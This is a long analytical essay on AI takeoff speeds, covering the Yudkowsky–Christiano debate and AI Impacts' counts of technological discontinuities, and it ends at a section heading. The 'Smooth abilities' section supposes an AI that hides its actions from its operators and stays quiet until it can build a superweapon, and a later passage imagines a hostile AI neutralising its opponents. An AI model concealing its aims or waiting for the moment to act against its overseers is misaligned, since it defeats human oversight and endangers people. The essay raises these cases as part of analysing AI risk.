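Yudkowsky's main example of a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, but the resulting brains were general enough to design nuclear power stations too. If a few genetic changes could add so many abilities at once, a small change to an AI system might do the same.

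Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. A process tends to make continuous progress on whatever it is optimising, but its progress on everything else can be very uneven. AI companies will be trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make those systems vastly more useful. Alexander illustrates the point with a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales soar overnight when it finally sets one up, but few companies would leave such an obvious gap for years.

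According to Yudkowsky, this explains why evolution found the step late, but not why the step exists. If a small change to a chimpanzee's brain can produce something that generalises so widely, designs with that property are possible, and AI developers might find one. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality, and that current training methods may lead along a smoother path, but he rejects smoothness as the default. Alexander sided with Christiano on this point and gave the comparison little weight. I would discount it less, because it shows that large steps are possible, though it is weak evidence about how likely AI companies are to take one.

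The human case is also only partly a one-time jump. By Yudkowsky's own account, the descendants of the first humans came to build power stations by adding new ways of thinking, which could spread very quickly by evolutionary standards because they needed no new brain structures. He mentions written language and science as innovations that made progress compound. Crossing the threshold thus started a much faster process, which produced nearly all of humanity's present advantage over chimpanzees.

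### Nuclear reactions and self-improvement

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule about worse versions. He has said he would find arguments for a discontinuity in AI fairly persuasive if they were anywhere near as strong as those that applied to nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky uses nuclear reactions to explain why self-improvement might begin abruptly. In a reactor, atoms release neutrons when they split, and these neutrons split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. After 10,000 rounds of fission, a factor of 0.999 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of the original reaction, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000 times. An hour before the first reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so,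 but in that state it had little use as a source of power.

Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky does not deny this, but thinks the gap may be a month or an hour. People took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution.

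Alexander doubts that the reactor comparison fits, because AI improvements don't decay as a nuclear reaction does and AI already gives researchers some help. If the human work needed for each breakthrough fell gradually to almost nothing, he argues, the final step to zero would make little difference. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff would require a long period in which better AI gives researchers no additional help, followed by a system that can do everything. Alexander sees no particular evidence for such a period.

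When a reactor passes the threshold, its growth rate goes from slightly negative to slightly positive, but its level doesn't jump. How fast it then grows depends on how long each round takes. If each round multiplies the reaction by 1.001, a doubling takes 693 rounds. These pass quickly in a reactor, where each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. If each round were a month of AI development, a doubling would take 58 years. If it were an hour, a doubling would take 29 days. So a self-improvement threshold would produce a fast takeoff only if AI systems went well past it or completed improvement cycles very quickly.

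Christiano's own forecast already includes rapid feedback. He suggests that AI might at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again six months later and again three months after that. He also describes how takeoff could be abrupt without any technical threshold. If people refused or were unable to use AI in AI research, and then one day began, years of unused ability could take effect at once.

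### Smooth abilities with sudden effects

Yudkowsky expects some kind of smooth trend to lie beneath even the most abrupt takeoff, but he doubts that it will help anyone predict what happens. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about it, but when it goes from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, it transforms society.

The motives of an AI system could produce a similar effect. Suppose a system wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it does. It has good reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then to act. A small gain in ability would then produce a large change in behaviour. Alexander gives the example of an AI that has an IQ of 200, doubling every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. Its best plan is to do nothing suspicious for a year. Outsiders would see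 slower progress than usual, then a sudden leap.

Barnett and the pseudonymous writer Gwern had a related argument about language models. Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in how well models predict text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection used for testing. Gwern replied that nobody could have used the trend to foresee which scores would bring which useful abilities. Christiano was unimpressed by this type of objection. He said that if benchmark scores don't matter, his opponents should name something that does, such as the number of jobs AI performs or the money people pay for it, and he would predict gradual progress in that too.

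Gwern and Yudkowsky are right that a smooth score doesn't reveal where the important thresholds are, but that makes the growth rate more important. If dangerous abilities appear at unknown points along a smooth curve, halving the doubling time halves the time between them. A one-time jump could carry AI past several at once, but later ones would still arrive at the old pace.

### Missing precursors and investment

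Yudkowsky also lists inventions that seem to have had no predecessor nearly as good. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers' early prototypes did not fly 80% more slowly than their working aeroplane. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet broke the trend in playing strength.

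Christiano attributes AlphaGo's success mainly to investment. Individual programmers had written many of the earlier Go programs before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. He expects fewer such surprises in areas where people already spend heavily, because somebody will already have made the obvious improvements. By the time AI can transform the world, he argues, a newcomer will be competing with an industry that has spent trillions of dollars on research.

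Sammy Martin, co-author of *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, makes the same distinction with historical examples. Guns improved through many small inventions. Powered flight arrived suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived suddenly, despite an enormous research effort, because a chain reaction needs every part in place. Heavy investment therefore makes a jump like AlphaGo's less likely, but would not prevent one like the atomic bomb's. Whether AI resembles the bomb depends on how intelligence works, and the two sides' views on that are mostly competing intuitions.

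### How a small lead could become decisive

The first company or country to build a very powerful AI might use it to overpower everyone else. Christiano thinks competition makes this less likely. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could profitably have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. The leader would then face rivals who were already rich and well armed.

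Yudkowsky thinks this assumes away the main dangers. The AI he fears has improved itself and invented new physical technology, and the version from six months earlier was not 95% of the way to either. The argument also assumes that developers can all control their most powerful AI and so use it safely. In his view, a responsible developer might have to hold back an AI it could not control, while a less careful one went ahead.

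But a small lead can become decisive without any jump. If AI ability doubles yearly, a developer six months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If ability doubles monthly, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable, and if it doubles weekly, about 67 million times. These figures assume that the rival can't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's work, which may become easier as the gap widens and the rewards grow.

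A continuous takeoff can still leave one side dominant. Barnett gives the rifle as a historical example. Rifles improved gradually, but countries that could make good ones still had a large advantage over those that couldn't.

### The objection to measuring takeoff by output

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks that world output is a poor measure of takeoff speed. He thinks the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters most and could come before output accelerates. Advances in AI would cause both, but each may require different abilities and come after a different delay. A new product has to spread through the world economy before it noticeably affects growth, while a hostile AI could bring about the point of no return just by neutralising its opponents.

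Kokotajlo supports this with the history of European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks others had already lost most of their chance to reverse this. The industrial revolution is usually dated to about 1760, and world growth really picked up around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it shows that power can shift decisively while total output stays close to its trend.

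Yudkowsky expects output to grow at only about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He argues that regulation would block many of the uses of AI that might otherwise raise output. AI could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design is no longer what delays vaccines. Even if AI could build houses cheaply, planning laws would still limit where they could be built.

Large differences in technology can also produce only small differences in output. Suppose AI makes half of the goods people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the prices of the rest unchanged, so that the same basket of goods costs 55% of what it did. If AI made the affected half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would still cost just over 50% of its original price.

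Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected output to accelerate first. He argued that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. He prefers to judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning incidents, how aware people are of the risks, and whether power is spread among many groups.

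I think his objection works against using output to measure danger. It is weaker against the claim about growth rates, because that claim can be restated in terms of AI capability. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates capability from output for this reason. If capability doubles faster, people have less time before the point of no return, whether or not output has started to rise.

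### Where the disagreement stands

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI progress to become extremely fast, but disagree about how fast it will be when AI first matches people at AI research. Extrapolating from existing trends, Christiano estimates that AI systems will then take about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. That would leave time for visible changes before the fastest growth. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress in a way that supports this calculation, asking "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

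The debate did little to settle the matter. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect fairly steady progress for a while, and if the sudden ending Yudkowsky predicts did come, nobody would survive to collect on a bet. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the result would be weak evidence about takeoff either way. Alexander reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four percentage points lower than before the debate.

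In 2021 Christiano predicted that a series of gradually better coding assistants would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and this has since come true. At the time, he considered even the best assistants useless. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. This counts against the idea that AI would contribute almost nothing to its own development until the last moment. It doesn't rule out a later jump, and world output has not yet had the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires.

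The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that, by early 2026, many people who worry little about AI expected AGI within ten years. She thinks the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives. She suggests measuring this by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year will bring once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in these fields.

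On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI improves its own software so quickly that it becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little during that time, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop must also include factories, chips and other physical equipment, so the same transformation takes years. Neither view requires a jump in AI capability. Cotra notes that cognitive ability would rise rapidly but smoothly even in her fast scenario. The two views differ over which parts of the economy AI must automate for growth to keep accelerating.

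Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think automated research might make science modestly faster, or might only prevent a slowdown. Some expect AI to keep economic growth in the richest countries at about 2% a year, or to raise it by half a percentage point.

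## How discontinuity counts work and why they miss accelerations

Christiano and Yudkowsky each had historical examples on their side, but examples can't show how common jumps are. Researchers at AI Impacts tried to estimate this by collecting long records of technological progress and counting the points where it jumped ahead of its trend. They found ten events that produced large, clear jumps. But a technology can speed up enormously without any such jump, so the count doesn't show that AI will progress at a fairly steady pace.

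### The method

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and others from a bounty or from image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers then chose what to measure, often based on which data existed. For example, the effect of the cotton gin, which takes the seeds out of cotton, might be measured by the amount ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginned cotton or the number of injured workers.

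AI Impacts scored each data point by calculating how many years the past trend would have needed to make the same progress, then subtracting the years that had actually passed. The project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), gives an example. A quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year stands at 600, and the next measurement, five years later, is 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

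A score of more than ten years counts as a discontinuity, and more than 100 years as a large one. Because of the subtraction, catching up doesn't count. If progress stops for a century and all the expected gains then arrive at once, the score is zero. The first step on a new measure doesn't count either. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts treats these cases separately.

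The researchers assumed that the past trend was linear or exponential unless the data very clearly followed something else, and they used the average rate between the first and last points of the period they had chosen. Because a high score means little if the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a researcher judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did.

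### The results

The project covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | Over ten years | Over 100 years | Robust | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust discontinuities, since some events affected more than one trend. Grace (2020), one of the project's main authors, lists the events in an update: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

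On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress. Of the 38 trends, 26 had none, while in trends with at least one the average share was 38%. The other 86% of progress includes smaller and less clear jumps and everything a technology gained by speeding up, as well as steady growth.

The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats the figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Even so, Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought.

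Discontinuities were much more common in some types of measure than in others. Features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend. Measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton a worker could gin in a day, had only 0.3. AI Impacts suggests a possible reason, using guns as an example. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets travelled at just over 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the gun would also cost far more, so buyers would see no large jump in value for money.

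Nuclear weapons fit this explanation. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but did not clearly make explosions cheaper. Similarly, a jump on a technical AI benchmark need not produce a similar jump in what customers get for their money.

### Why accelerations slip through

Suppose that data points come t years apart, and that the rate of progress rises to m times its old value. The next data point then shows mt years of progress at the old rate. Since t years have passed, it scores

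t(m − 1) years.

If the rate doubles and the data are yearly, each new point scores at most one year, well below the threshold of ten. But after 20 years the quantity has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 years at the old rate, so it is 20 years ahead of its old path. If someone had measured the same quantity only once every 20 years, the first measurement after the change would have scored 20 years and counted as a discontinuity.

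| Time between data points | Score if the rate doubles | Increase in the rate that scores ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.08 years | 121 times |
| 1 year | 1 year | 11 times |
| 5 years | 5 years | 3 times |
| 10 years | 10 years | 2 times |
| 20 years | 20 years | 1.5 times |
| 100 years | 100 years | 1.1 times |

A level jump gets the same score however far apart the measurements are. A jump worth 12 years of past progress scores 12 in both monthly data and data taken every 20 years, because the method subtracts the ordinary progress made between the two measurements. But the method is less likely to register an acceleration when measurements are more frequent.

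In widely spaced data, by contrast, ordinary variation can look like a jump. If data points are a century apart, growth only 10% faster than the past average puts the later point ten years ahead of the trend. The project's figures for European book production, which come every 50 or 100 years, contain five discontinuities of more than ten years, but the researchers judged none of them to be robust.

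Another rule makes accelerations part of the trend. When growth seems to have sped up, the researchers generally start a new trend at the third point of the faster pattern, because they expect faster progress only after two surprising results in a row.

If a quantity has risen by 2 units a year for 50 years and then starts rising by 24, its first measurement at the new rate scores 11 years. The second scores about nine, because the first has already raised the average. If the researchers then start a new trend, the third and all later measurements score zero. The final count contains one discontinuity of 11 years, but after 20 years at the new rate, the quantity is 220 years ahead of its old path.

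Faster progress also usually makes people break records more often. Suppose each record beats the last by an amount that used to take ten years. If progress becomes five times as fast, a new record comes every two years and scores eight. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, a new record comes about every five weeks and scores 9.9. The score never gets above ten, however fast progress becomes.

The same limit applies to Solomonoff's self-improving computers, whose slowest doubling takes two years. If each doubling counts as one record, none can score more than two years, even when the researcher never updates the baseline, so the entire explosion would pass without a discontinuity. Yearly data would show a discontinuity only in the fourth and final year. AI Impacts' remark that a research feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity is therefore a large concession, since many people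 who expect a fast takeoff expect such a loop.

### Land speed records

Land speed records are a real example of all this. In 1963, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2024), Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at an average of more than 407 miles per hour (mph), breaking a record that had stood for 16 years. The website Lynceans puts the old record at 394 mph. Breedlove and his rivals broke the record ten times in two and a half years, raising it to 601 mph by November 1965.

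AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* compares how fast the record rose just before and just after the second jet car, in 1964. It had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, and from then through 1965 it rose by 164 mph a year, about 90 times as fast. Yet when measured against a single linear trend through all the records, the data contain no discontinuity of more than ten years.

The steps were too small to count as discontinuities. Each of the ten records beat the last by about 21 mph on average. Earlier cars had gained several mph a year over the long run, so 21 mph equaled only a few years of progress at that rate.

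The researchers also tried dividing the history into several linear trends, which gave four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The first two were the third and fourth jet records. The third record, 434 mph in October 1964, was 21 mph faster than the second, a gain that would have taken nearly 12 years at 1.8 mph a year. After the fourth, no other record in the burst was more than ten years ahead of the trend, as one would expect once the faster rate had become the baseline. But the total gain between Breedlove's 1963 record and November 1965 would have taken about 107 years at the old rate, and the two discontinuities account for only 25 of those years.

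This acceleration did not last. At 164 mph a year, the record would have passed 1,000 mph in 1968, but the last of Breedlove's cars peaked at only 675 mph in the 1990s. Seen over several decades, the effect of jet engines was a one-time jump in the record. The discontinuity count in 1965 would have been the same if the faster rate had continued for another fifty years.

### Chess and image recognition

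Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a discontinuity of more than ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Elo rating of the best chess program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware, so they wouldn't reflect the strength of a special-purpose machine such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The most notable departure from the trend was a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program at about the same time. Another AI Impacts page dates this jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, which suggests that the scores are imprecise.

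Because the data are yearly, the annual gain in rating would have had to grow more than elevenfold to count as a discontinuity. If chess programs had started improving twice as fast in 1995, the first new rating would have been only one year ahead of the earlier trend, and the faster pace would soon have become the new trend. The lack of discontinuities is good evidence that the best program on ordinary computers never jumped far ahead of its trend. The evidence that its pace hardly changed is the graph, which is close to a straight line.

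The image recognition case is AlexNet, a neural network that labelled photographs in the 2012 ImageNet contest much more accurately than earlier systems had. The researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare it with. They measured progress by the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend on all three. On the plain error rate, even a perfect system would be less than ten years ahead if the rate had been falling each year by more than an eleventh of what remained.

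The ImageNet data also end with AlexNet in 2012, so this analysis could not have detected whether AlexNet started a period of faster progress. That trend and the chess trend provide little evidence about the general-purpose AI systems that people now worry about.

### When past progress was slow

Years of past progress are an intuitive unit, but they can make small changes look huge. A tiny improvement on an almost flat trend equals centuries of past progress, while a very large improvement on a steep trend may equal only a few years. The following examples come from the project's data.

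| Event | New record as a multiple of the old | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral, 1569 | 1.01 | 138 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889, compared with all earlier structures | 1.77 | about 9,400 |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889, compared with structures then standing | 1.77 | 54 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945, energy per unit of weight | about 2,400 | about 6,800 |
| Pellets shot into space, 1957, height after one day | 645 | 35 |

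So the Eiffel Tower scores higher than nuclear weapons, although it was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder. The height of the tallest structure had grown from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to 169 metres in 1884, an average of 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, the tower's extra 131 metres represent more than nine thousand years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* also compares new structures with the tallest one standing at the time. Several very tall church spires had collapsed or burned down, so later holders of the standing record were shorter than those spires. Builders in the 1870s and 1880s were raising the standing record by about 2.2 metres a year, and the Eiffel Tower was only 54 years ahead of that trend.

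Beauvais Cathedral was two metres taller than the previous tallest standing structure. At the long-run average rate, a two-metre gain would have taken 158 years. Only 20 years had passed since the last record, so the cathedral represented 138 years more progress than expected. Under the project's definitions, this is a large discontinuity.

The researchers dealt with the worst of these cases by judging whether scores were robust. They did not consider the cathedral's score or the Eiffel Tower's 9,400 years robust, though they accepted the 54-year figure. But this judgement can't correct the opposite error, because a point that scores less than ten years is never counted. The pellets beat a record that had been doubling about every 3.7 years, so even a 645-fold increase scored only 35 years.

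If an AI capability doubles every year, it must jump more than a thousandfold to score over ten years. An overnight tenfold improvement would score 3.3 years, less than the departure in computer chess in 2008. A ten-year threshold may suit bridges and ships, but in a field as fast-moving as AI it would miss most of the jumps people would care about, as well as the accelerations.

### Ship size and the choice of curve

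Sometimes the method counts an acceleration as a series of jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) applies it to the largest class of British warship between 1637 and 1876. Measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, the ships' tonnage has eleven discontinuities worth more than ten years of progress at the past rate, and their weight has six. If the past trend is modeled as a hyperbola, neither measure has any.

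The hyperbola fits because one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in roughly a straight line over time. In the growth equation dA/dt = a·A^(1+p), this corresponds to p = 3, so the growth rate rises eightfold when tonnage doubles. An exponential forecast would keep falling behind such a trend. New record ships often came seven to thirteen years apart, long enough for the shortfall to count as a discontinuity.

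The history of the ships supports this reading. The *Ville de Paris*, the *Hibernia* and the *Queen*, built between 1795 and 1839, scored 31, 25 and 41 years in tonnage, but none seems to have used technology dramatically different from that of earlier ships. The *Warrior* of 1860 is a better candidate for a real jump, because it was one of the first two warships with armour plating and an iron hull. It scored 77 years on the exponential trend and nine years on the hyperbola.

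Near the end of a hyperbolic trend, however, almost any jump counts as only a few years of progress. This hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869, so a ship can be ahead of the trend by at most the number of years left until then. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the tonnage of the largest earlier warship. It scored 11 years on the hyperbola instead of about 400, and 11 was the highest score possible. With p = 3, a ship twice as large as the trend predicted would have scored 9.6 years, and one a hundred times as large would have scored 11. The AI Impacts researchers call the lack of discontinuities near the end unsurprising, and note that ship size must have stopped following the hyperbola soon afterwards.

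Nuño Sempere investigated the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* and avoided having to choose a curve. He counted the years until someone built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern*, which took 41 years, until 1899. Because this method measures the lead against later ships, the score would have been smaller if progress had sped up after the launch. The score also can't be calculated until other shipbuilders catch up.

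The *Great Eastern* was a very large level jump by all of these measures except the hyperbola, and one of the clearest jumps in the collection. But it was a commercial failure, and it did little to speed up the trend, since shipbuilders did not follow it with a run of still larger ships.

Sempere also examined the time needed to travel around the world, where whether some events count as discontinuities depends on the scale. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts as equal progress. Sempere considers the second scale more natural because the linear trend would eventually predict negative travel times. Aeroplanes overtook ships and rockets later overtook aeroplanes, but improvements in nineteenth-century ships were no sign that rockets were coming.

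### What the count was meant to find

The AI Impacts researchers set out to learn how easy it was to find large surprises and in what circumstances these tended to occur, not to measure accelerations. The rule about starting a new trend makes sense for that purpose, because someone who has seen two unusually large steps in a row has reason to expect a third and would be wrong to keep forecasting at the old rate.

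The method also needs no hindsight, because it compares each data point with what people could have predicted from earlier data. A fairer comparison of jumps with accelerations would have to look further ahead, for example by measuring how far the quantity has moved ahead of its old trend after a fixed period, such as 20 years. A jump worth 12 years of past progress would score 12, while a doubled rate would score 20. In general, a rate m times the old one overtakes a jump worth J years after J/(m − 1) years, which is the earlier crossover formula in different units.

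This alternative also has drawbacks. Nobody can calculate the score until the period is over, and the result depends on extending the old trend for decades beyond the point where it ended. Other events may also affect the quantity during that time, making it harder to tell which invention caused the change.

The researchers did look for accelerations separately. For land speed and several other cases, they reported the rate of progress before and after each marked change. Grace noted that 15 of the 38 trends had changed rate fairly sharply at least once.

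## Lasting changes of rate in technologies and world output

Grace also noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends that changed rate sharply, at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. If the pattern is real, a jump is often the first sign of a new rate and a reason to expect more fast progress. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should probably check before relying on it.

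Twenty of the 38 trends had a discontinuity of more than ten years, and 14 of those changed rate at such a discontinuity. At most one of the other 18 changed rate sharply. Some of this apparently strong association comes from the counting method, because a single acceleration can be counted as both a discontinuity and a change of rate when measurements are far apart.

The pattern is also hard to apply to a particular jump. The twenty trends had 88 discontinuities in total. If just one discontinuity in each of the 14 trends coincided with a sharp change in rate, then only about one in six of all the discontinuities did. The share may be higher, because a trend could have had several.

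Jumps and rate changes might go together because a new technology often brings its own rate of improvement. According to AI Impacts, the fastest Atlantic crossing averaged 5.8 knots in 1493 and 18.6 knots in 1884. Aeroplanes improved much faster than ships from 1903 onwards, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the ocean until 1919. The first non-stop flight averaged 106 knots, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate, and by 1945 the record was 288 knots. The record jumped because aeroplanes were already faster than ships when they gained the range to cross, and it then rose faster because aeroplanes were improving faster. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was a jump in ship size that did not start a faster trend.

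### How long the new rates lasted

A higher growth rate outweighs a jump only if it lasts. The next table compares five cases, using rates from AI Impacts and Grace's update. Most of the durations are estimates, explained below.

| Measure | Old rate | New rate | Discontinuity at the change | Duration of the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest superconductor | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 140 years | Less than three decades |
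| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 19 years | Less than 20 years |
| Light intensity | About 0.5% a year | About 90% a year | About 1,000 years, not robust | 65 years, on average |
| Book production | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | None that was robust | Until about 1800, when the data end |
| Tallest structure | About 1 mm a year | About 1.3 metres a year | More than 1,000 years | About a century |

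A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and for decades the record temperature rose slowly. In 1986 they found superconductivity in a new family of ceramics. A ceramic discovered the next year worked above 90 kelvin (about −183°C), 140 years ahead of the trend, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. At the new rate of 5.7 kelvin a year, adding as much as the 1987 jump did would have taken about eleven years. If that rate had continued from 1988, some material would have superconducted at the freezing point of water by 2014, but nobody had found one by then.

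The jump in airspeed was much smaller. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, an experimental British jet, raised the record to a speed that the earlier trend would have taken another 19 years to reach. The record also began rising eight times as fast, at 129 mph a year, and at that pace the faster growth would add more speed than the jump had in less than three years. The faster growth did not last either, since twenty years of it would have taken the record past 3,000 mph by 1976, a speed that no piloted jet has reached.

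Light intensity is the best evidence that lasting rate changes matter. In 1943 scientists produced argon flashes, extremely bright bursts of light from shocked gas, which were about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. At that trend's rate of 0.5% a year, 1,000 years of progress is a gain of roughly 150 times, or seven doublings. Over the next 65 years, increasingly intense lasers added about sixty more doublings, an average growth rate of 90% a year. This growth may have come in several smaller jumps, but together they still produced a much faster rate for decades.

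The printing press also seems to have raised the growth rate of book production without producing a clear jump. Over three centuries, production would have grown about sevenfold at the old doubling time of 104 years and about 126-fold at the new one of 43 years. The press did apparently cause a steep fall in book prices, but so had the earlier switch from parchment to paper.

The pyramids show how badly an extrapolation from a new rate can fail. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres. Five successive pyramids, beginning with Djoser's, then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, at more than a thousand times the earlier rate. Another century at that pace would have taken the record to about 280 metres. But nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, almost four thousand years later, and nothing exceeded the tallest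 pyramid's height by more than a fifth until the Eiffel Tower.

For AI takeoff, the number of doublings matters more than the number of years. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so faster growth would need to last only that long to produce one, even if it then stopped. Light intensity doubled sixty times at its new rate, book production went through about seven doublings before the data end, and the pyramids went through three and a half. Airspeed and superconducting temperature improved quickly in their own units, but neither came close to ten doublings.

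### Three accounts of world output

World output has a much longer record than any single technology. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it over the past million years from population figures and rough estimates of income per person. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so his estimates for that period mainly follow population.

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to list how long each doubling of output took, beginning in the year 0.

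| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The next doubling had already taken more than 20 years when Christiano wrote. He thinks growth accelerated tremendously but gradually. Measured in doublings instead of years, about half of history falls within the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he considers periods of fast and slow acceleration both fairly common. He expects doubling times eventually to fall to ten years, then five, two and one, but has little idea whether this will start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

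Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures with newer population estimates going back to two million BC, then fitted a combination of three exponentials, which he calls growth modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy | Doublings of world output from the mode |
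|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Hanson combines an old mode producing x with a new one producing y by the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), in which a sets how abrupt the change is. If a equals 1, total output is the sum of the two. A very large a makes the economy switch to the faster-growing mode as soon as that mode produces more, and an a close to 0 spreads the transition over a long time. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Farming therefore took over quite sharply and industry slowly, perhaps because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

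In Hanson's model, the economy grew more than a hundred times as fast in each new mode as in the last. If the next transition were similar, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thinks such a transition could come within a century, though he bases this on very few past transitions. His growth rates have been more reliable than his dates, since fitting the model only to data before 1900 gave almost the same doubling time for industry but put the transition forty years later.

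A third account puts everything on one accelerating curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world output since 10,000 BC with the equation

growth rate = s·y^B,

where y is output and s is a constant. B is the same feedback exponent as p in the earlier equation for AI capability. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. The fitted equation reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign that growth is unstable and not as a literal forecast.

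He adds random shocks, so that a plague or an early invention can affect everything that follows. His account for Open Philanthropy shows twenty simulated histories, all starting from the real output of 10,000 BC. One explodes by 3000 BC, while others still have not exploded by AD 5000.

Roodman argues that economists find steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. Their standard models produce steady growth largely because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If an economy instead invests in technology as it does in everything else, its growth can accelerate. For example, an economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it adds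 four units of each input instead of one, raising each from two to six. Output then grows ninefold, compared with fourfold in the generation before.

### Whether the Industrial Revolution was a break

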